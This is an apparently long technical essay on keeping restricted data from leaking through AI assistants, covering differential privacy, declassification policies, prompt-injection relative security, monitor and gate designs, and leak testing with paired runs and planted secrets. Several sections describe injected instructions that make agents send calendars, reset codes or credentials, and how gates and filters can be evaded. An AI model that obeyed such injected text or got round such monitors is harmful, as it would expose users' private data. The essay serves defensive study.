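Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular documents through additional training. Noninterference requires the weights after unlearning to have the same probability distribution as they would have had if the documents had never been in the training data. Retraining the model from its last clean version, without the documents, meets that standard. A shorter procedure might lower the probability of known sentences from the closure memos until the model stops producing them, but that is not enough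 to meet the standard, since paraphrases and shifts in tone may remain. The procedure also takes the memos as an input, so the final weights can depend on them in a new way, for example by making the model unusually vague about Heron.

Refusal training and unlearning may well reduce the number of leaks, and a company that has already deployed a contaminated model has good reason to use them while it trains a replacement. But they cannot support the claim that the note does not depend on the list.

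### Differential privacy

Differential privacy differs from these remedies in that it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It is a property of a randomised procedure, here the training method T, and it limits how much any one record can change the result. Training is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set B of possible weights,

P(T(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) ∈ B).

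With ε = 0, the weights have the same distribution whatever the record contains. This is probabilistic noninterference for the record, so the model learns nothing from it. With ε = 1, no outcome is more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with one version of the record as with another. The limit also applies to everything the model later writes, unless the record reaches the answers by another route. Training methods for large models usually satisfy a looser version, which allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

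For the company, the weak point is the phrase "one record". The closure of Heron may appear in a memo, a budget, several calendar entries and dozens of emails. Suppose that 50 records in the training data would be different if Heron were not closing. To get from one dataset to the other, change the records one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so 50 changes can multiply it by at most

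(e^ε)⁵⁰ = e^(50ε).

A bound of 1 per record becomes a bound of 50 for the group. If the employee thinks Heron is as likely to be on the list as not, a bound of ε limits her chance of guessing correctly to e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| Records that mention the closure | Bound for the group | Largest ratio of probabilities | Limit on a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
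| 50 | 50 | About 5 × 10²¹ | Practically 100% |

The last row means that the theorem no longer rules out a correct guess, not that she will make one. A certificate can exclude only what the theorem rules out. To bring the bound for 50 records back to 1, the company would need ε = 0.02 for each record, which requires far more noise during training. It would also need to know in advance how many records reveal the closure, so someone would have to find the calendar entries.

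Bhatt and colleagues argue that ε must often be large to keep a fine-tuned model useful, and that protecting whole groups of records reduces quality too much for the method to be practical. They give no measurements for the second claim, which is probably too strong for secrets that occur in only one or two records. But for a company whose departments keep thousands of related documents from one another, differential privacy gives a much weaker guarantee than leaving those documents out of training. It is more useful as an extra safeguard in a model that follows the all-documents rule, for example to protect individual customers whose details appear in documents that every permitted user may read.

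### Training on classified data

Defence agencies face the same choice with much larger stakes. In early 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the US defence department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, as far as was publicly known, language models in classified settings had only read such data while answering questions. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, and the department would keep ownership of the data and first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

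In that account, the official's remarks on clearance cover the companies' staff, who would see the data only in rare cases and with the appropriate clearance, but not who could use the finished models. Who can use the models matters more for noninterference, because the engineers need access for a limited period, while thousands of people may query the models for years.

A general clearance level would not be enough, since intelligence agencies also divide information of the same level into compartments and admit people only to those their work requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave Fortune an example in German (2026), *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets*. An analyst who works on Iraq has no work reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask a model trained on everything for the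 sources' real names. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for systems that retrieve from a separate library for each clearance, so he has a commercial interest in that alternative. But his example follows directly from the all-documents rule, under which the analyst could use the model only with permission to read every report in its training data, including those on China.

Under that rule, the department would need a model or a module for each compartment, or would have to restrict a combined model to the few people admitted to all of them. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called this a catch-22, because a model with enough data to do its job has too much to reveal. As of April 2026, the department's own platform, GenAI.mil, handled only unclassified work. An official told German that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to discuss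 the timeline or software architecture.

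## Releasing part of the restricted data on purpose

Some useful tasks require restricted data to affect what a low-clearance reader sees. Suppose Ruth, a director, has the assistant answer emails from people who want to meet her. It checks her private calendar and replies with the times she is free. If her Tuesday afternoon fills up, the reply changes, so paired runs with the same email and different calendars produce different outputs. This assistant fails strict noninterference even though it does what Ruth wants.

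### Stating the exception

A declassification policy makes an exception to noninterference. It specifies what the agent may release, who can authorise the release, who may receive it, and when. Ruth's policy might allow the assistant to tell anyone who asks for a meeting which half-hours she has free in the next two weeks. This permission would last until she withdraws it.

Write δ(h) for the part of the restricted data h that the policy releases. A deterministic agent complies if

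F(p, h) = F(p, h′) whenever δ(h) = δ(h′).

For an agent that samples, the two distributions must match instead. Two calendars with the same free half-hours must therefore lead to the same reply. If Ruth is busy at three on Tuesday, the reply may leave out three o'clock, but it must read the same whether the entry is "Dentist" or "Heron: last steps". If δ releases nothing, the condition is ordinary noninterference.

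The company can meet this condition without trusting the model. A few lines of ordinary code can compute the free half-hours and pass only those to the model that writes the reply. The sender then observes A(p, δ(h)), as in the one-run-per-clearance method but with the released part in place of the default value. If the model instead reads the whole calendar and is told to mention only free times, the company again has to show what the model did with the rest.

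Release policies often depend on events. In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) writes these policies as annotations in a program. Each annotation specifies a value that an observer may learn and, if necessary, the conditions under which they may learn it. For example, a password check may tell the user whether a guess was right. Its policy releases the number of guesses so far and, while that number is below ten, whether the latest guess matches. The policy has to release the count because a user can tell when the limit takes effect.

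Naumann points out that even a few guesses may be too many if there are few possible passwords. Someone who gets ten guesses at a random four-digit code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. But an employee who knows that exactly one of 20 projects will close can identify it half the time with ten guesses.

Definitions of permitted release are easy to get wrong. Naumann corrects a framework from a 2018 paper he co-wrote. The paper's main proof had a significant flaw. The authors announced a correction when presenting the paper, but a later check with proof software found mistakes in the details of the correction too. The company therefore has good reason to keep δ simple enough for the directors to read.

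### Limits on the size of an answer

Short code cannot work out every permitted answer. For example, a model has to read a confidential email thread to learn whether it contains an objection to a meeting date. FIDES can give this job to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed set of values. A policy can then let the planner act on the answer, even though the planner could not act on free text from the same source. As with the eight fixed posting times, a choice among eight answers carries at most 3 bits, and a yes/no answer carries at most 1.

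If the quarantined model has n possible answers, seeing its answer can multiply a reader's chance of guessing the secret by at most n. This limit depends only on the number of possible answers, so it holds even if the model picks the answers that leak the most. The reader has one best guess for each answer. The probability that a given answer appears and her guess is right is at most the prior probability of the most likely secret, so her total chance of guessing right is at most n times that probability. For example, if there are eight equally likely closure lists, a single choice among eight answers can raise her chance from 1/8 to 1, which reveals the list completely.

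Repeated questions add up. Twenty yes/no answers can form

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

different sequences, which is up to 20 bits. If the company has 20 projects, there are also 2²⁰ possible closure lists. An employee who asks "Will this one close?" about each project gets the whole list, although no answer carried more than one bit.

Each secret needs a single budget for released bits, shared across all conversations and employees. If each conversation had its own budget, an employee could start a new conversation to get more bits, and if each employee had one, colleagues could pool their answers. The number of bits charged to the budget must reflect every outcome the reader can see. If the assistant can answer "yes", "no" or "I can't tell", each answer can reveal up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and 20 answers can reveal up to 31.7. Once the budget runs out, the assistant must refuse every further question,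 whatever the answer would have been.

A budget for released bits cannot replace a policy on content, because a single bit can reveal whether Heron is closing, and that may be the only fact an employee wants.

### Comparing the agent with one that ignores injected instructions

Writing δ for every task takes a lot of work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead derives the permitted release from the task. The method applies to agents like CaMeL, where a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A monitor allows or denies each tool call. The attacker writes some of the emails or web pages that the agent reads, and sees some of the messages the agent sends.

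Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. A pair of secrets leaks if the attacker can supply the same text in two runs that differ only in the secret, and observe different messages. Write D for the set of all pairs that leak under some choice of text. The agent is relatively secure if

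D(agent) ⊆ D(reference).

In the first case, the user has authorised the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model obeys. The assistant has broken its instructions but still passes, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting. The definition allows this comparison because the attacker may send the reference agent different text.

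In the second case, the assistant also holds a private reset code, and the injected instruction asks for that too. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the assistant fails.

Older definitions give different results for the first case. The assistant violates noninterference outright. Robust declassification requires that an attacker cannot influence what a system releases. Even the honest plan fails this requirement, because the sender's email determines whether the calendar is sent. A programmer can make the plan pass by explicitly endorsing the test for a meeting request.

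### When to revoke tools

A monitor can stop injected calls by revoking tools, and Dongol shows that the timing matters. These three plans contain the same steps in different orders:

```
Late:    read email     read secret    revoke Send
Middle:  read email     revoke Send    read secret
Early:   revoke Send    read email     read secret
```

With the late order, the model can follow the email's instruction after the plan has read the secret and while `Send` still works, so it can send the secret. The middle order protects that secret, but the model can still send data left in the agent's memory from an earlier session. Only the early order is secure against any instruction in the email, provided each injected instruction makes a single call.

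The general theorem requires the monitor to revoke every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restore them. An agent that handles many requests needs its tools again, so a second version of the theorem lets the monitor restore them at the start of a new session, provided that session retains nothing from the old one. If the agent loads saved notes that an attacker may have influenced, the monitor must treat the notes as untrusted and revoke the tools again.

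Revoking `Send` before the assistant reads the email also prevents the assistant from replying to it. This loss does not violate relative security, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and cannot reply either. A monitor that denies every call would also satisfy relative security, so the company has to test separately whether the assistant still does its job.

### Approving a tool or an exact message

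An agent that has read untrusted text can ask its user for approval before sending a reply. In one kind of approval that Dongol examines, the user approves the next use of `Send`. An injected instruction can then make the agent send private data before the planned reply. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the reply the user wanted. A limit of one message per run has the same weakness, because it restricts how many messages the agent sends but not which ones.

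Approving the exact message is safer. Suppose the user approves "Tuesday at three", but an injected instruction makes the model try to send a private value s first.

| Private value | Injected call | Planned reply | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| s differs from the approved reply | Denied | Sent | "Tuesday at three", at the usual step |
| s equals the approved reply | Sent | Denied, because the approval is used up | "Tuesday at three", one step earlier |

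An attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages learns nothing about s, but one who can also time them learns whether s equals the approved reply. The reference agent always sends the reply at the planned step, so the agent being tested fails against the attacker who can time messages. Holding replies until a fixed time, as with the weekly note, would hide the difference in timing.

Dongol gives verdicts of this kind for 25 small example agents. AI coding tools helped write the proofs, about 31,600 lines in all, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them.

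### What relative security leaves out

The method needs a fixed plan, so it does not apply to agents such as FIDES. It also assumes a trusted planner and tools whose replies do not depend on the call. A search engine run by the attacker would violate the second assumption.

The model may follow any injected instruction and put any secret into the call. But the proofs fix in advance the steps at which it follows such instructions, so they don't cover a model whose decision to act depends on a secret. This matters for the company, because a trained model's choice of action may well depend on the closure list. The definitions also omit probabilities and side channels such as packet sizes.

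The definition can also miss leaks through the number of messages sent. For an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages, Dongol's definition compares two runs only if the attacker receives the same number of messages between one untrusted read and the next. If an instruction makes the assistant send an extra message only when Heron is on the list, the definition never compares the two runs that would reveal the leak.

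One objection to relative security is that a leaky plan passes. If the plan posts the whole closure list to all staff, the reference agent does too, and no injected instruction can add to the leak. The same applies to subtler leaks, because Dongol counts the model's normal work, such as summarising an email, as part of the plan. If the model writes a blander note whenever Heron is on the list, even without an injected instruction, the reference model does too. Relative security would then accept the note, although the overall method is meant to rule it out.

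Dongol answers the objection with a disclosure bound, δ. The company chooses δ and proves that the reference agent reveals nothing beyond it. If the full agent is relatively secure, a theorem extends the same bound to it, so the harder proof about δ no longer has to cover injected instructions. The company still has to write δ and show that the honest model complies with it.

The definition also doesn't limit how much information the agent leaks. Suppose an employee may ask the assistant to confirm one guess at the closure list, but an injected instruction makes it send her the whole list. The agent still passes, because she could have told any two lists apart by guessing one of them, so every pair that leaks from the agent also leaks from the reference agent. Dongol gives a similar example and defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects it. In that version, the reference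 agent's input may depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secrets.

### A model that decides what is safe to release

The company may want a rule that no short program can apply, such as "staff may discuss any project as long as nothing comes from the closure list". Some systems give this decision to a model. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe FlowSeal, which combines label tracking with such a gate:

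1. The system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. When the agent reads something, code outside the model notes which of those records it contains.
3. Before the agent writes or shares anything, the same code checks the destination. Trusted recipients get the message and blacklisted ones do not.
4. For everyone else, a separate model call receives the relevant records and the proposed text, and replies SAFE or BLOCKED.

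The gate never receives the conversation, so an attacker cannot argue with it directly. The agent cannot skip the gate, because the code runs it on every outgoing call to an unknown recipient. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the gate wrongly returns SAFE.

The proof does not say how often that happens. It would hold equally well for a gate that always replied SAFE, since every leak would then count as a gate error. What the company gets from the theorem is

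P(leak) ≤ P(the gate wrongly passes at least one message),

and only experiments can estimate the right-hand side. Shim and colleagues replaced the gate with fixed answers to measure its contribution. The attacks in this test presented a request for secrets as ordinary shared work.

| Gate | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
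| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

An agent with only a basic prompt leaked 52.2% in the same test, so the parts of FlowSeal other than the gate's judgement cut leakage by just over half. The gate's judgement removed nearly all of the rest. The 1.3% in the second row must either have leaked by a route the gate does not cover or reflect mistakes by the model that scored the leaks.

With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked across eight kinds of attack, far fewer than with defences that rely on instructions to the agent. But in runs where release was correct because the data's owner would consent if asked, FlowSeal delivered the records 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. The main reason was that the agent asked for consent less often.

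A low leak rate can add up to a high risk over repeated attempts. In one of the attacks, at least one item leaked in 2.4% of runs. If an attacker made one independent attempt a week at that rate, the probability of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.976⁵² ≈ 72%. Shim and colleagues identify paraphrase as the gate's main failure, and an attacker who knows this can succeed more often than average.

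Even a gate that never made a mistake would not give noninterference, because its verdict depends on the protected records. Suppose the assistant infers from the public directory that Heron is winding down and says so in the note. The gate is instructed to block text that confirms a protected record, so it would block the remark if Heron is on the closure list and could pass it otherwise. As with CaMeL's retries, staff would then get a blander note when Heron is on the list. A gate that reads the list therefore releases information about it, and δ has to account for that release.

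### Filters that look for secrets in the output

Other filters search for the secret itself. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, compared detectors on 2,000 invented tasks in which four small models worked together and could read files containing passwords and access keys. Their detector, also called PRISM, combines 16 signals into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each token as a model produces it. It masks the token if the score reaches 0.30 and stops the output at 0.60. Some signals detect text shaped like a key, and others detect when the next token becomes unusually predictable, as it does when a model copies a long string.

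In the table, recall is the share of secrets in the output that the filter caught.

| Filter | Tasks with a leak | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – |
| Presidio (pattern scanner) | 65.8% | 5.4% |
| TruffleHog (pattern scanner) | 64.2% | 7.0% |
| A language model as judge | 63.1% | 8.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% | 28.0% |
| detect-secrets (pattern scanner) | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Trained classifier | 19.2% | 52.0% |
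| Trained span tagger, which marks suspect passages | 15.0% | 56.2% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 71.2% |

The ranking is informative, but some figures should be read with caution. The language-model judge has the same results in every column as another baseline, BasicGuardrail, so its results may not fairly measure model judges. Tapwal and colleagues report no false alarms for any filter, yet 30.8% of the tasks without a leak had PRISM risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, above the level at which the design stops the output. They describe these outputs as masked but not fully stopped, which does not match the stated thresholds.

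More importantly for the company, a task counted as a leak only if the final output contained a secret verbatim. A closure list has no recognisable format, and "Heron" is an ordinary word that may appear in the note for innocent reasons. Such a filter would also find nothing in a sentence about archiving files, even if that sentence becomes more likely when Heron is on the list. PRISM is a sensible way to catch access keys, but its 0.0% leak rate does not measure this kind of dependence.

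### Models that check data-flow rules

A gate can also check how an agent derived a result. In 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested this on the US tax rule that only half of a meal expense is deductible. Two frontier models, at several levels of reasoning effort, received the rule, a database query and its results, and had to decide whether the query broke the rule. Each setting used ten queries, five of which followed the rule. Neither model classified more than half of the queries correctly at any setting. GPT 5.5 did better than Claude Opus, but only by rejecting every query, which gave it a score of 50%.

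The test was small and covered a single rule, and DAPLab used it to promote its own alternative. The test also differs from the task in FlowSeal, where the model compares a text with records it can read. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a capable model can trace where data came from when it sees only a query and its output.

The alternative, Data Flow Control, rewrites each query so that the database checks every result against the rows that produced it. In DAPLab's example, the check increased a query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11. A policy can require that any published figure combine records from a minimum number of people. Such a rule still needs a cumulative limit on repeated questions. If the assistant may publish the total salary of ten employees and then of the same ten plus Omar, a reader can subtract the first total from the second to get Omar's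 pay.

The checks do not yet track data between an agent's tool calls or across several turns, so they cover only part of the route from the closure list to the note. Policies may also call a language model for judgements, such as whether a receipt looks like it is for a meal, and those policies are only as reliable as the model's answer.

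## Testing with paired runs and planted secrets

The guarantees described so far assume, for example, that every label is right and that the model service keeps nothing between calls. The company can test these assumptions by running the finished assistant with different closure lists and comparing what staff would see. These tests can expose a leak and estimate its size, but they can't cover every closure list and every request, so the company still needs the arguments about design.

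### How to run a paired test

1. Freeze every public input: the request, the staff directory, the date, the instructions, the tools and the model version.
2. Prepare two versions of the restricted data.
3. Run the assistant many times with each version, in random order, starting each run from a clean copy of the store.
4. Record everything in F, the list of what readers observe: wording, recipients, posting time, length, and whether a note arrives at all.
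5. Compare the two sets of records.

Each version of the restricted data must be consistent across every source. If the tester removes Heron from the closure list but leaves "Heron: last steps" in a director's calendar, both versions reveal the closure to the assistant, and the test will miss a leak from the calendar. If a declassification policy allows the note to state how many projects will close, both lists must contain the same number of projects.

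The random order in step 3 protects against changes over time. If all the runs with Heron on the list took place on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, the effects of an overnight server update could look like a leak.

The 2²⁰ possible closure lists for 20 projects form about 550 billion pairs. In principle, the company needs to test only pairs that differ in one project. Changing one project at a time can turn any list into any other, so if no single change affects the distribution of outputs, no combination of changes does. That still leaves about 10.5 million pairs, of which the company can test only a sample.

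A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one, so it needs a control. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a person's income influences an agent's tool calls even when the agent does not copy the figure. In a control condition, the agent has permission to use the income, which checks that the output changes when it should. The company can run a similar control by planting a leak in a copy of the assistant, such as an archiving sentence that appears more often when Heron is on the list.

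### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the sentence about archiving files appears with probability p₁ if Heron is not on the list and p₂ if it is. A common approximation for the number of runs needed with each list is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power). For probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35, the formula gives

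7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

| Without Heron | With Heron | Runs with each list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | About 160 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | About 1,370 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | About 33,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Small differences still matter because they add up over repeated notes. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35, an employee's chance of guessing correctly would rise from 52.5% after one note to about 65% after a year of independent notes about the same list.

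The formula also holds only if the tester chose the sentence in advance. Checking 20 features of the note at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average. Dividing the 5% among the 20 features corrects for this but raises the number of runs needed from 1,370 to about 2,600.

Some leaks are visible in a single run, as when an invented project name from the closure list appears in the note. If the true rate of such leaks is p, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p = 0.01, so 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

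That bound covers only the kind of run the company tested. If all 300 runs used the standard weekly request, the result doesn't apply to runs in which an employee asks about Heron directly. And if the assistant is deterministic, 300 runs with identical inputs provide no more evidence than one.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the list

Paired runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the restricted data. When a server batches requests, the other requests can change a reply's wording. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) traced other differences to the hash seed, a random number that affects how Python orders some collections.

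One study examined Agent Security Bench, which runs agents on 400 test cases and records whether each attack succeeded. The benchmark stores tool names in a collection whose order depends on a seed, so the seed determines the order in which the model sees them. On a deterministic server, repeating a run with the same seed reproduced all 400 verdicts for each of seven agents. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts. In 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same tool order, no verdict changed.

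Most of these changes were not visible in the overall share of successful attacks, which moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Sorting the tools alphabetically made reruns agree but introduced a bias. The attackers' tools all had names starting with capital letters, which Python sorts first, and some models are more likely to choose the first tool on a list. For one agent, 118 attacks succeeded with the list in reverse order and 193 with it sorted.

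The company can test more reliably by giving both runs in a pair the same seed and tool order, then changing the seed and order for the next pair. If it ran every test of one closure list with one seed and every test of the other with a different seed, it could mistake the effect of tool order for a leak. Using a single seed throughout would avoid that false alarm, but the company could miss a leak that happens only when the tools appear in another order.

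The company should also rerun the assistant with the same list to see how much its outputs vary anyway. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs through commercial services, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. But counting how often pairs of runs differ can miss a real effect. Suppose a sentence appears in 50% of notes with one list and 60% with the other. Exactly one of two notes will contain the sentence half the time, whether the notes come from different lists or both come from the first. The company therefore has to compare how often the sentence appears with each list.

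A randomisation test can then show whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The tester calculates the difference between the two groups of notes, then recalculates it for every other way of dividing the same notes into two groups of that size. With six notes from each list, there are 924 possible divisions, including the actual one. If only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference this large, the probability of such a result by chance is 2/924, or about 0.2%. The test requires no assumption about how the notes vary, but with six notes per list it can detect only large differences.

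Failed runs need their own category. In one case, the model server rejected every request, and the benchmark reported that no attack had succeeded. If the company counted missing notes as clean, it would overlook an assistant that fails more often when Heron is on the list. LLMbda's theorem permits this difference in failure rates.

### Using a classifier to look for leaks

A tester who doesn't know what to look for can train a classifier to predict which closure list was used to produce each record, then measure its accuracy on records it has not seen. If the classifier is right with probability a, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, by the earlier formula for the best guess. This estimate is also subject to sampling error. A classifier that does no better than chance is only weak evidence that the records don't depend on the list, because a better classifier might succeed.

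Researchers built leakage estimators for ordinary software well before AI agents. *Blindfold* (2026) cites LeakWatch (2014), which estimates leakage from Java programs, and F-BLEAU (2019), which treats the system as a black box.

*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents using a language model as the classifier. In its shopping test, a user's request comes with private background, such as a collapsed pension fund. A generator writes a second version with the same request but different background. The classifier then reads everything the shop receives, including searches, products viewed and messages to the shop's own assistant, and tries to pick the true background from the two. To remove the classifier's own biases, the researchers present the two backgrounds in both orders and subtract the preference it shows when given an empty record.

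The classifier's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. For an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, the advantage was 0.56, so the classifier was right 78% of the time. With a privacy instruction added, the advantage was 0.62, so the instruction did not help. A separate model checked each run for disclosures, but in the runs it passed, the advantage was still between 0.23 and 0.29. The agent had replaced private facts with vaguer ones. For example, when a user mentioned a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

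Training an agent not to mention private facts can make the problem harder to see. In one experiment, such training reduced mentions to 2% within 16 steps, but the advantage stayed between 0.31 and 0.88. The advantage reached zero only when the agent stopped answering the shop's assistant. He and colleagues instead trained an agent to behave the same way with both backgrounds. On tasks that required talking to the shop's assistant, this training reduced the advantage from 0.809 to 0.031 and raised task success from 58.6% to 83.8%.

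These results are good evidence that paired comparisons find leaks that a search for forbidden content misses. They do not show that the trained agent is safe against every observer. The accompanying proof covers all observers only if the score used in training is the exact likelihood ratio, which a language model can only estimate. If the company trains its assistant this way, it should test the assistant with a classifier that was not used in training.

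### Generating tests for the monitor

The coded parts of the assistant, such as the label tracker and the policy checks, run quickly and give the same result every time, so they can be tested automatically on large numbers of random programs. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues did this in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) for a small simulated machine that tracks labels as it runs. They used QuickCheck, which generates random cases and looks for one that violates a stated property. Each case was a pair of programs that differed only in constants labelled secret. If both finished, everything public in the machine's memory had to match.

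With a first, naive set of label rules, QuickCheck soon found this pair:

```
push 1            (public)
push 0 or 1       (secret)
store
halt
```

The `store` instruction writes the first number into the memory position given by the second. The memory starts as 0, 0 and ends as 1, 0 if the secret is 0, or as 0, 1 if the secret is 1. Every value in memory is labelled public, so an observer can read off the secret. Smith describes the same leak through array positions.

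Hriţcu and colleagues first tried giving the stored number the label of its position as well. QuickCheck then found a second counterexample, in which the location of the restricted label depended on the secret. The rule that finally worked forbids overwriting a public value at a position that depends on a secret. LLMbda uses this rule, which is called no-high-upgrade.

Across a series of increasingly complex machines, the method found simple counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. Its speed depended heavily on how the programs were generated. A random program may test nothing because it fails almost at once, for example by trying to add when there are no numbers to add. Checking that the two machines still match after each step can also find bugs much faster than comparing only their final states.

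The company could generate random plans that open files, branch on their contents, save and post. It could then run each plan twice, with a different closure list each time. A stand-in that returns prepared text can replace the language model. If the design is meant to keep the list out of the planner's context, as FIDES does with variables, the tester can compare the exact text the model would receive in the two runs. Even a one-character difference reveals a fault, so this check does not need thousands of samples. Fenton's five-line program, which gets past CaMeL's labels, is short enough for a suitable generator to find.

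Passing these tests gives more reason to trust a monitor but does not prove it correct. Hriţcu and colleagues used testing to correct their most complex machine and then wrote a machine-checked proof for it. Tests that use a stand-in for the model can't detect restricted data in the model's weights or a model service that retains data from earlier calls.

### Planting secrets

A planted secret is an invented item that nobody would write by chance, so finding it even once in the wrong place shows that restricted data got out. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends putting invented names, addresses and record numbers into a system's inputs and documents, prompting for them directly and indirectly, and flagging any that appear where they should not. The company could add an invented project with an unusual name to a test copy of the closure list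 and search every sink for that name.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines planted secrets with paired runs. In its privacy test, a user asks about one customer's document while the context also contains another customer's record, with a planted secret and an instruction to reveal it. A control run leaves out the other customer's record. The benchmark has three kinds of test, with eight cases each. The researchers ran every case and its control with each of six defences on two small Qwen3 models, for a total of 576 runs. No planted secret or forbidden action appeared in a control run.

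The table shows the privacy test, with 16 attack runs for each defence.

| Defence | Share of runs that leaked | Secret removed before the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 | Never |
| Markers around untrusted text | 0.562 | Never |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0.125 | Never |
| Removing records the user may not read | 0 | Always |
| All defences combined | 0 | Always |

The last column is the most useful. Its zeros alone are weak evidence, because a true leak rate of 17% would still produce no leaks in 16 runs about 5% of the time. But the model never received the secret in those runs, which explains the zeros and gives a reason to expect more of them. The markers' apparent harm is less certain, because nine leaks against three could be chance in such small samples.

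Alpay and Alpay point out that finding no planted secret does not prove zero leakage, since the search would miss a paraphrase. Their control also removes the secret and the malicious instruction together, so it cannot separate the two effects. To test for noninterference, the company would keep the record in both runs and change only its restricted contents.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used planted secrets on a much larger scale in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and code that people download for their agents. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and selected 3,156 whose text or code handled passwords or access keys suspiciously. They ran each one in a sandbox with fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill, and monitored network traffic, files and program output. They ran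 each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with a planted attack.

A skill needed manual review if it leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs or at least one of the three attack runs. Reviewers examined 1,427 skills and judged that 907 used credentials in a declared and necessary way. The other 520 had problems, including 83 that were malicious. Leftover debugging messages that printed a credential made up 73.5% of the problems due to carelessness. Agent frameworks copy a program's printed output into the model's context, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve it. The company's inventory therefore has to include whatever its tools print.

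The two-of-three rule is a reasonable way to avoid flukes in a survey, but it is unsuitable for a certificate. A tool that leaks in 30% of ordinary runs would leak in at least two of three runs only about 22% of the time. A unique marker needs to reach a reader who should not have it only once to show a leak.

### Finding a leak and certifying that there is none

A tester can prove a leak by repeating the run that produced it, but finding no leak does not rule out leaks on untested prompts. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) analyses how much harder it is to certify that no leak exists. Feng and Stiller fix a set of permitted prompts, a way of choosing output tokens, and a judge, which is a program that checks whether an output contains protected content.

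Checking a claimed leak takes one run of the model and the judge, given the prompt and the random numbers used. Deciding whether any leaking prompt exists is NP-complete. To prove this, Feng and Stiller construct a model that outputs the secret only if the prompt solves a given logic puzzle. Finding a leak then means solving the puzzle, and certifying that there is no leak means proving that the puzzle has no solution. For deterministic models, certification is co-NP-complete, so the absence of leaks has no short proof in general unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

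If the company instead accepts prompts that leak with probability up to 1%, certification falls into co-NP^PP, a class believed to be harder still, because the verifier also has to count how many random outcomes leak for each prompt. The same holds for any fixed limit strictly between 0 and 1.

These results describe the worst case over all possible models, and Feng and Stiller identify several exceptions:

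- If all the randomness is in one final draw from a table of probabilities that a computer can work out efficiently, the counting step disappears and the problem returns to co-NP.
- For some simplified attention models, certification takes a manageable amount of time. Their early layers combine only nearby tokens, one final attention head covers the whole prompt, and the model makes a deterministic choice between two outputs. With two layers that each cover the whole prompt, the problem is co-NP-complete again.
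- A trusted filter that replaces every output the judge flags with a safe one guarantees that no flagged output gets through.

None of the simplified models resembles the one in the company's assistant. The filter works on any model, but its guarantee covers only what the judge recognises.

Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited test misses. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to remember invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of the request. They ran all the prompts on 48 combinations of secret and model version and found at least one leak in 30 of those combinations.

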